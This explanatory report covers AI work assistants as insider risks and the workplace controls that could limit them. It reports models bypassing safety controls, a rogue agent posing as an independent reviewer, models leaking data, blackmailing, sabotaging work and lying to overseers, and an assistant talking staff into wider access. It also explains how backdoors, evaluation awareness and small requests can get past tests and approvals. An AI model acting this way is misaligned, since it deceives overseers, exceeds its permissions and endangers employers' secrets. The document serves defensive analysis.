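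Using more manipulative cues did not reliably increase the model's influence. Participants were less likely to change their minds or act as the model urged when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their minds when it spoke badly of other people. These correlations come from an exploratory analysis and do not establish causation. But they suggest that counting obvious manipulation is a poor way to measure the danger, since some of the most obvious kinds may be the least effective.

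None of these tests measured whether people revealed secrets. Google DeepMind (2026) tracks whether someone could misuse a model to change beliefs and behaviour in ways that might cause severe harm, but an engineer can reveal a blade's dimensions without changing any of her beliefs. *CogManip* (2026), which is cheaper to run, covers 1,000 scenarios and 13 models, but a language model plays the user and another AI system judges the result.

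Developers also look for hidden aims by testing how models behave in simulated situations. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Anthropic also monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model had bypassed safety controls in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, apparently to finish users' tasks.

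Behaviour this rare can easily escape a test. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it happen at least once in n runs is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A test of 1,000 runs has about a 10 percent chance of revealing behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs. Testers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance.

More test runs would not reveal a backdoor if none of them contained the trigger. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, a model answered normally until a prompt mentioned a particular name. If the trigger were the name of a company's confidential turbine project, a developer outside that company would have no reason to try it.

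Short tests can miss manipulation that depends on a long relationship. A model that asks for access only after helping someone for months might behave perfectly in every hour-long conversation. Testers could give it an invented record of a year's work with an employee, but they would have to guess which kind of history might lead it to misbehave, and the record might be obviously fake.

Even much simpler behaviour can take time to appear. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of a system card, Anthropic allowed 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview before making it available to staff as an agent. Several teams ran about 12 kinds of assessment at once and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviour. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation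 awareness* that the company should report how much difference this makes.

Tests for hidden aims cannot rule out hijacking, because a hijacked model may have no hidden aims to find. Developers test separately how easily outsiders can hijack an assistant. The security company Gray Swan built one such test with government institutes in Britain and the United States. It covers 37 scenarios, including theft of private data, and Fable 5.1 resisted the attacks better than any earlier Claude model. The attacks described aim at immediate harm, such as sending data out or destroying it. Results on them would not show whether an outsider could make an assistant question an employee for months. A hostile operator could also add new instructions after the model had passed every test.

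### The cost of reading employees' conversations

Because tests before release can miss so much, an employer might want to monitor conversations after release, but this could expose what employees have told the assistant about a divorce or an illness. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82 percent of participants rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Removing names would not solve this. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) warns that small details accumulate over a conversation and may let someone infer facts the user never meant to reveal.

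Monitoring can also discourage people from seeking help, even with fixing a mistake at work. An employee may use a personal chatbot instead, and then the employer has no record of the conversation and no control over who operates the chatbot.

Keeping the conversations also creates a store of secrets that a spy could steal. Employers do not fully control this, because a supplier may keep conversations too. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic keeps all traffic with Claude Fable 5 for 30 days, even for customers who previously had agreements that it would keep nothing. Anthropic logs any staff access, does not train models on the material and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases, but a thief could still learn a lot in that time.

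An employer could have people review whole conversations, have software flag suspicious ones, or record only what the assistant writes.

| Method | What it might catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| People review whole conversations | Patterns over several weeks, if reviewers read enough | Greatest intrusion, and a large store of secrets |
| Software flags conversations for people to read | Obvious signs, and sequences like those in known scams | False alarms expose innocent employees' conversations |
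| The employer records only the assistant's side | Promises of secrecy, appeals to the relationship and requests for access | Reviewers may not know whether the employee raised a subject herself |

Recording only the assistant's side of a conversation suits this problem well, because almost all of the signs appear in what the assistant writes. The record would include its questions about alloys and approvals even without the engineer's answers. This method protects privacy only partly, since a reply that offers sympathy about a divorce also reveals the divorce. If the engineer declined to discuss a subject, the record might not show it, and a reviewer would then not know that the assistant had returned to the subject after she refused.

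Software would intrude less if it alerted the employee before anyone else. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a freely downloadable model partly so that future versions could run on a user's own computer, although their prototype sent conversations to a server. An alert could show the engineer that her assistant had asked about the blade in three unrelated tasks, and she could decide whether to report it. She could also ignore the alert if she was knowingly helping the assistant. Most people in these experiments flagged nothing, even when they had a button for it.

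Reading whole conversations is easier to justify when there is a specific reason, such as an unexplained request from the assistant to open the design store. Reviewers could start with the conversation containing that request and read earlier ones only if they found something suspicious.

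## Which workplace controls would limit the harm?

An employer can limit what a hostile assistant obtains even if nobody notices the manipulation. If the turbine engineer's assistant persuades her to open the restricted design store, the drawings may still be safe because a colleague must also approve the access, or because the assistant cannot send anything outside the company. The evidence for such controls comes mostly from ordinary computer security and a few incidents. Nobody appears to have tested them against an assistant that exploits trust.

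### Limiting what the assistant can open and send

Under the need-to-know rule, someone with a clearance may see only the secrets at her level that her work requires. Computer security specialists apply much the same rule to software and call it least privilege.

New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) wrote *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) with agencies in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. The guidance recommends giving an AI agent only the access its task requires, withdrawing that access when the task ends, and never letting the agent change its own permissions.

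ASD's ACSC, the Australian co-author, illustrates the danger with a hypothetical company that lets an agent handle purchasing. The company gives the agent broad access to finances, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits all the agent's access, and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

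At the turbine company, an assistant using the engineer's identity could normally open everything she can. The company could instead give the assistant its own identity, with access to one folder for one afternoon. Someone who hijacked the assistant the next day could not use it to open that folder. The store's log would also show whether the engineer or her assistant had opened each drawing.

An assistant could persuade staff to loosen these limits over time. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which compares human and AI insiders, warns that an AI system might get a systems manager to widen its access by claiming that it cannot do its job otherwise. Such claims will often be true, which makes false ones hard to spot. If extra access expires automatically, a mistaken approval at least won't be permanent.

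Narrow access also makes a hostile assistant rely more on people for information, and no permission setting stops the engineer from typing three dimensions into a chat. Letting the assistant send information only to approved places applies both to what it reads and to what people tell it.

Blocking outgoing data is probably the best-supported control against a hijacked assistant, because data theft by prompt injection depends on a way to send the data out, as the attack on Copilot's memory did. It does much less against a hostile operator, who may receive the conversations as part of the service.

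An assistant that cannot search the company's files or the web is much less useful. The agencies behind the joint guidance, including CISA and the National Security Agency in the US, nevertheless advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Parts of the US government have gone well beyond that limit. Pistillo and colleagues report that the Pentagon has AI models on classified networks and lets agents built by its staff on GenAI.mil work with its most sensitive unclassified data.

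Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since offered advice that is easier to follow. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the centre recommends that organisations first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, since some agents only make suggestions while others act with little or no supervision. In many office jobs, an assistant that drafts emails for the employee to send would provide most of the benefit.

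### Requiring a second person's approval

If two people must approve a sensitive release, an assistant that has won over only one of them cannot get the information released. The joint guidance recommends human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, with the system's designers or operators, not the agent, deciding which actions those are.

In the July 2026 incident, Sinan Can Demir caught the rogue agent's malicious code although he had no formal role in approving it, which is some evidence that having a second person look at code helps. But one of the agent's false accounts had posed as an independent reviewer, so a company has to verify who its approvers are and record their decisions somewhere the assistant has no write access.

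A second approver adds little protection if the same compromise affects both people's assistants. Suppose the engineer's assistant requests access to the design store, claiming it needs to check a tolerance. Her manager, who has forty requests to review, asks his own assistant for a summary. If both assistants run on the same backdoored model, or both read a document with the same hidden instructions, the summary may repeat the false reason.

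A simple formula shows how much this matters:

both = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the chance that each of the two approvers wrongly allows a harmful request, and r is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If p is 20 percent, harmful requests get past both approvers 4 percent of the time when r is 0 and 12 percent when r is 0.5. When r is 1, 20 percent get through, the same as with one approver. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured r for people who share an assistant.

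The manager can judge independently by checking the actual list of files and their destination, and by asking the engineer in person why she needs them. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other's work. Two vendors' models are unlikely to share a backdoor, but one planted document could still hijack both. The joint guidance recommends approval by several agents for moderately important decisions, but warns that a compromised agent can exploit the trust between agents. Approval by several agents is least convincing when they are all copies of one model.

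An assistant could also stay below the threshold for a second approval, for example by asking for one drawing a week. Counting requests over several months would make this harder.

Approval takes time as well. If a company had 200 requests a week and each took a colleague ten minutes, it would lose about 33 hours of work a week, and the colleagues would probably become less careful. It makes sense to require a second person's approval only for new access to restricted stores, bulk copying and sending sensitive material outside the company. Approval doesn't cover what the engineer says in conversation, because there is no file to approve.

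### Rules for the assistant's behaviour

An employer can also restrict how its assistant talks to staff. The assistant should not promise secrecy, say that it needs or loves the user, or ask personal questions that the task does not require.

Employers could ban assistants from promising secrecy and lose almost nothing, because an assistant usually cannot keep such a promise. The empathetic chatbots in the trial by Zhan and colleagues made these promises, but the trial did not separate the effect of the promises from the effect of sympathy.

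The argument against letting an assistant claim need or affection rests on human cases such as Mariam Thompson's. An assistant that said a refusal would hurt it would be using a weaker form of the pressure she felt. Few employees would miss such claims if their work assistant didn't make them.

The rule about personal questions has better experimental support, since in that trial the chatbots that rarely asked for personal details received almost none. But the rule would not stop an assistant from asking relevant questions about a secret project, and the answers may be more useful to a spy than personal details.

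If the employer writes these rules as instructions to the model, a compromised or misaligned model may ignore any of them. The rules could still help expose such a model, because an employee who knows that the company's assistant is not supposed to promise secrecy has a clear reason to report it if it does. A separate program could also block some forbidden sentences before the employee sees them.

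Limits on memory protect better against a hijacker because they can remove a planted instruction. An assistant might remember facts about the turbine until the project ends and nothing about the engineer's private life. She should be able to see and delete what it remembers, and the company should log every change. These limits would also prevent the assistant from bringing up in November what she said in March about a colleague who had missed a promotion. However, the supplier may still have the old conversations after the memory is cleared.

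Warmth and memory also help people, which is the main argument against restricting them. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that when two Chinese platforms gave users ten days' notice that their customised AI characters would disappear, some users mourned characters modelled on dead relatives. The article also cites research in which even brief exchanges with a chatbot eased loneliness, especially among the most isolated older adults.

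At work, an assistant with memory saves the engineer from explaining her project again every morning. If the company's assistant has a cold tone and no memory, she may use a personal app instead.

An employer can allow an assistant to be kind but forbid expressions of personal attachment, which kindness doesn't require. For example, the assistant could tell an employee that it is sorry her father died, but not that it would miss her if she stopped talking to it.

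### Reporting a suspicious assistant

Americans with security clearances already have to report certain contacts under Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells cleared staff to report any contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity, and to give the service involved, the names of the people and the dates. They must also report worrying behaviour by others who have access to classified information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, explains that contacts with people met through social media must be reported if they fit the directive's criteria.

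These reporting duties fit an AI assistant badly. *Security Clearances & Foreign Contacts*, a guide from the job site ClearedJobs.Net, defines a foreign contact as any person who is not a US citizen or national, and a program has no nationality. An employee who suspects that a foreign service has hijacked her assistant probably does have something to report, because the directive covers suspected intelligence entities. Her duty is much less clear if she has only noticed the assistant asking odd questions. If the model is misaligned rather than hijacked, there may be no foreign entity involved.

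Agencies could fix this without waiting for a new directive. *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3* notes that paragraph E.7 lets agency heads require additional reporting, so an agency could add suspicious behaviour by AI systems to its reporting requirements.

British guidance has a similar gap. According to Martin and Mercer, the National Protective Security Authority, which advises organisations on insider risk, has since 2023 defined an insider as "any person" with authorised access or knowledge. GSA Global says the authority's newer guidance treats insider risk as a problem for the whole organisation. Responding to a concern about an assistant would need that approach, since security officers may not understand the software and the IT department may not know which projects are secret.

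Fear of punishment is a bigger obstacle to reporting than definitions are. By the time the engineer suspects her assistant, she has usually told it something, and she would have to admit this to report it. ClearanceJobs warns that entering protected information into an unauthorised AI system can put someone's clearance and job at risk and may lead to criminal charges. It adds that agencies' rules on AI are changing quickly and that many employees do not know them. Someone who is unsure whether she broke a rule may say nothing.

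Even senior officials can get into trouble for sharing sensitive information with an AI assistant. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) mentions a controversy over CISA's acting director, who uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception to the rules.

Security Magazine published advice that employees should feel safe reporting mistakes before they become major breaches. Mika Aalto, who runs the security training company Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that "fear-based monitoring" and punitive training have failed to change behaviour. His company sells an alternative, and neither article gives measurements. But the argument for making employees feel safe to report is persuasive for this risk, because the employee may be the only person who can notice an assistant trying to elicit secrets.

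An employer could promise not to punish anyone who promptly and honestly reports what they told an approved assistant. It would still need penalties for deliberate leaks and concealment, since some people do pass on secrets deliberately. The promise would prevent the employer from pursuing some cases it otherwise could have.

The report should go to a person, through a channel the assistant cannot read. The company can then suspend the assistant's access and preserve the conversation. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling rogue AI agents, from preparation to recovery.

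### Checking the supplier, then checking again

Before a company buys an assistant, it can ask who owns the supplier, who can read the conversations, and which outside components the product uses. The joint guidance recommends keeping a register of trusted components and allowing only approved versions of tools. These measures protect against a careless or obviously hostile supplier, but they are much weaker against a backdoor because the supplier may not know that its model has one.

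Approval also goes out of date. Martin and Mercer warn that organisations may examine an upgrade less thoroughly than the original system, although new training data can change how it behaves. Suppliers can alter parts of a system without users knowing. The contract should therefore require notice of significant changes, and the company should repeat its original tests after each one. It could try the new version with a few employees first and keep the old one ready in case something goes wrong.

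Delaying updates also creates a security risk. Microsoft's fixes for the Copilot attacks were product changes too, so a customer that spent three months reviewing them would have remained exposed throughout. Urgent security fixes need faster review than new models do.

A change of ownership deserves at least as much attention as a new model. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that CISA advises organisations to review their agreements for using AI. The sale of Character.AI shows which terms to look for, since the November contract was meant to transfer users' chats without fresh consent. An employer could insist on advance notice of any sale and the right to leave and have its conversations deleted before the new owner takes over. A small company may lack the bargaining power to get such terms.

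Governments could examine some sales themselves. FDD proposes that US agencies assess companion platforms through a process modelled on Team Telecom, which reviews foreign investment in telecommunications for security risks. The proposal covers companion apps, so the sale of an ordinary workplace assistant to a foreign buyer might not be reviewed.

### Should employers treat the model as an insider?

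Pistillo and colleagues make the most direct case for treating AI models as insider risks in a June 2026 memorandum from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. They reason that an insider is someone with authorised access whose actions can damage national security, intentionally or not. AI models now have that access, and in experiments they have leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged work and lied to the people overseeing them. The memorandum concludes that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human staff.

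Most insider-threat programmes are still written for human insiders, as the memorandum complained. CISA revised its main guide in September 2026, but the insider is still a person in the accounts of it from SecureWorld and Security Today. SecureWorld reports that the new material on AI concerns its use to deceive employees. Security Today adds that the guide also covers insiders who poison training data or put sensitive information into unapproved tools.

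Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke misconduct in conditions like those the model will work in. They also recommend continuous monitoring that can block harmful actions, and further controls that would still work if a model got past both the testing and the monitoring. Agencies should decide in advance which behaviour would lead them to revoke a model's access, much as they do for people with clearances.

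The phrase "functionally indistinguishable" fairly describes the damage. A leaked list of informants is just as dangerous whether a linguist or a program leaked it. Official definitions of insider risk also include unintentional harm, so applying them to a model doesn't require settling whether it can intend anything.

The comparison with a human spy is a misleading guide to controls. Unlike a person, a sound assistant can turn hostile within seconds of reading one hidden instruction, and deleting the instruction can turn it back. A backdoored model may also be talking to thousands of employees at once, which no human spy could do. An employer can also restore an earlier version of a model.

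Martin and Mercer identify other differences between human and AI insiders. Testers might evaluate a language model in a day, but judging a person's trustworthiness takes much longer. A model has no debts or criminal record to check, and it is unclear whether anyone can hold it accountable. Deterrence would have to target the outsiders who might manipulate it. Martin and Mercer also matched measures for human insiders with measures for AI. They found that access controls, monitoring and reporting channels carried over well, but background checks had only loose equivalents. They call the evidence on both kinds of insider "flimsy".

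Pistillo and colleagues themselves suggest that the risk from models may be higher, because programmes for monitoring people already exist. They also acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in adversarial experiments may not do so in use. Nobody knows how often deployed models misuse their access compared with employees, so the claim that the risks are equal goes beyond the evidence. The recommendations don't depend on that claim, since a model with access to secrets needs testing and monitoring even if it is far more reliable than a person.

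*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* raises a stronger objection to relying on tests. It claims that no test before deployment can detect an "agentic insider threat". This is true by definition, because the survey defines such a threat as a model that behaves correctly under evaluation. The claim does not show how many misaligned models would pass. Tests can still catch those that misbehave during testing, and the other controls have to deal with the rest.

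The memorandum barely addresses personal trust. It lists cleared personnel among the resources that models can reach, but blackmail is its only example of misconduct aimed at a person. An employer that tested only for the memorandum's examples of misconduct would miss an assistant that asked friendly questions to obtain secrets. Testers could add a simulated colleague who knows something that isn't in the files and see whether the model tries to get the colleague to reveal it.

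### What China's companion rules leave out

China regulates the emotional side of AI more extensively than other countries do. Its rules, which took effect on July 15, 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and sustain emotional interaction with the public. According to Just Security, Article 8 forbids providers from making users emotionally dependent by catering to them excessively, and from using emotional manipulation to push them into decisions against their own interests. Article 10 requires privacy safeguards and warnings about overdependence. Providers must also tell users that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take a break after two hours, and reassess safety after a major technical change.

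China's rules exempt work assistants that do not involve sustained emotional interaction. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* noted that the December 2025 draft also excluded systems that companies use internally. The final rules still apply only to services for the public, so they seem not to cover an assistant that a company runs for its own staff, even if employees come to confide in it.

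General-purpose tools are harder to classify. According to Just Security, a writing assistant can become a confidant, and the rules provide no clear way to deal with products that serve as both. So far, China's largest platforms have removed custom characters and left their general assistants alone.

Extending the rules to offices would not solve the problem, because they protect users from decisions that harm them, and an employee may lose nothing by revealing her employer's secret. She can also answer an assistant's questions without being emotionally dependent on it. American state laws on companion chatbots focus on children and suicide prevention, so American employers will mostly have to write their own rules for workplace assistants.

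The table compares the main controls. It leaves out hostile operators, because an employer's best protection against them is its choice of supplier and the terms of the contract.

| Control | Hijacked assistant | Backdoored assistant | Misaligned assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow access that expires | Leaves less to steal | Leaves less to steal | Helps, unless it talks someone into widening its access |
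| Limits on outgoing data | Probably the best protection | Stops data from reaching the attacker | Stops leaks, but not misuse inside the company |
| Independent second approver | Works if he has not relied on the same planted text | Works if he does not rely on the same model | Works if he does not rely on the same model |
| Limited, logged memory | Removes planted instructions that would otherwise last | Does not remove the backdoor | Makes a long campaign harder |
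| Rules for behaviour | May expose it | May expose it | May restrain or expose it |
| Tests before use and after updates | Measure how easily outsiders can hijack it | Probably miss an unknown trigger | Catch it only if it misbehaves in tests |
| Safe reporting by staff | Can end the attack early | Can reveal a pattern across employees | Can reveal a pattern across employees |
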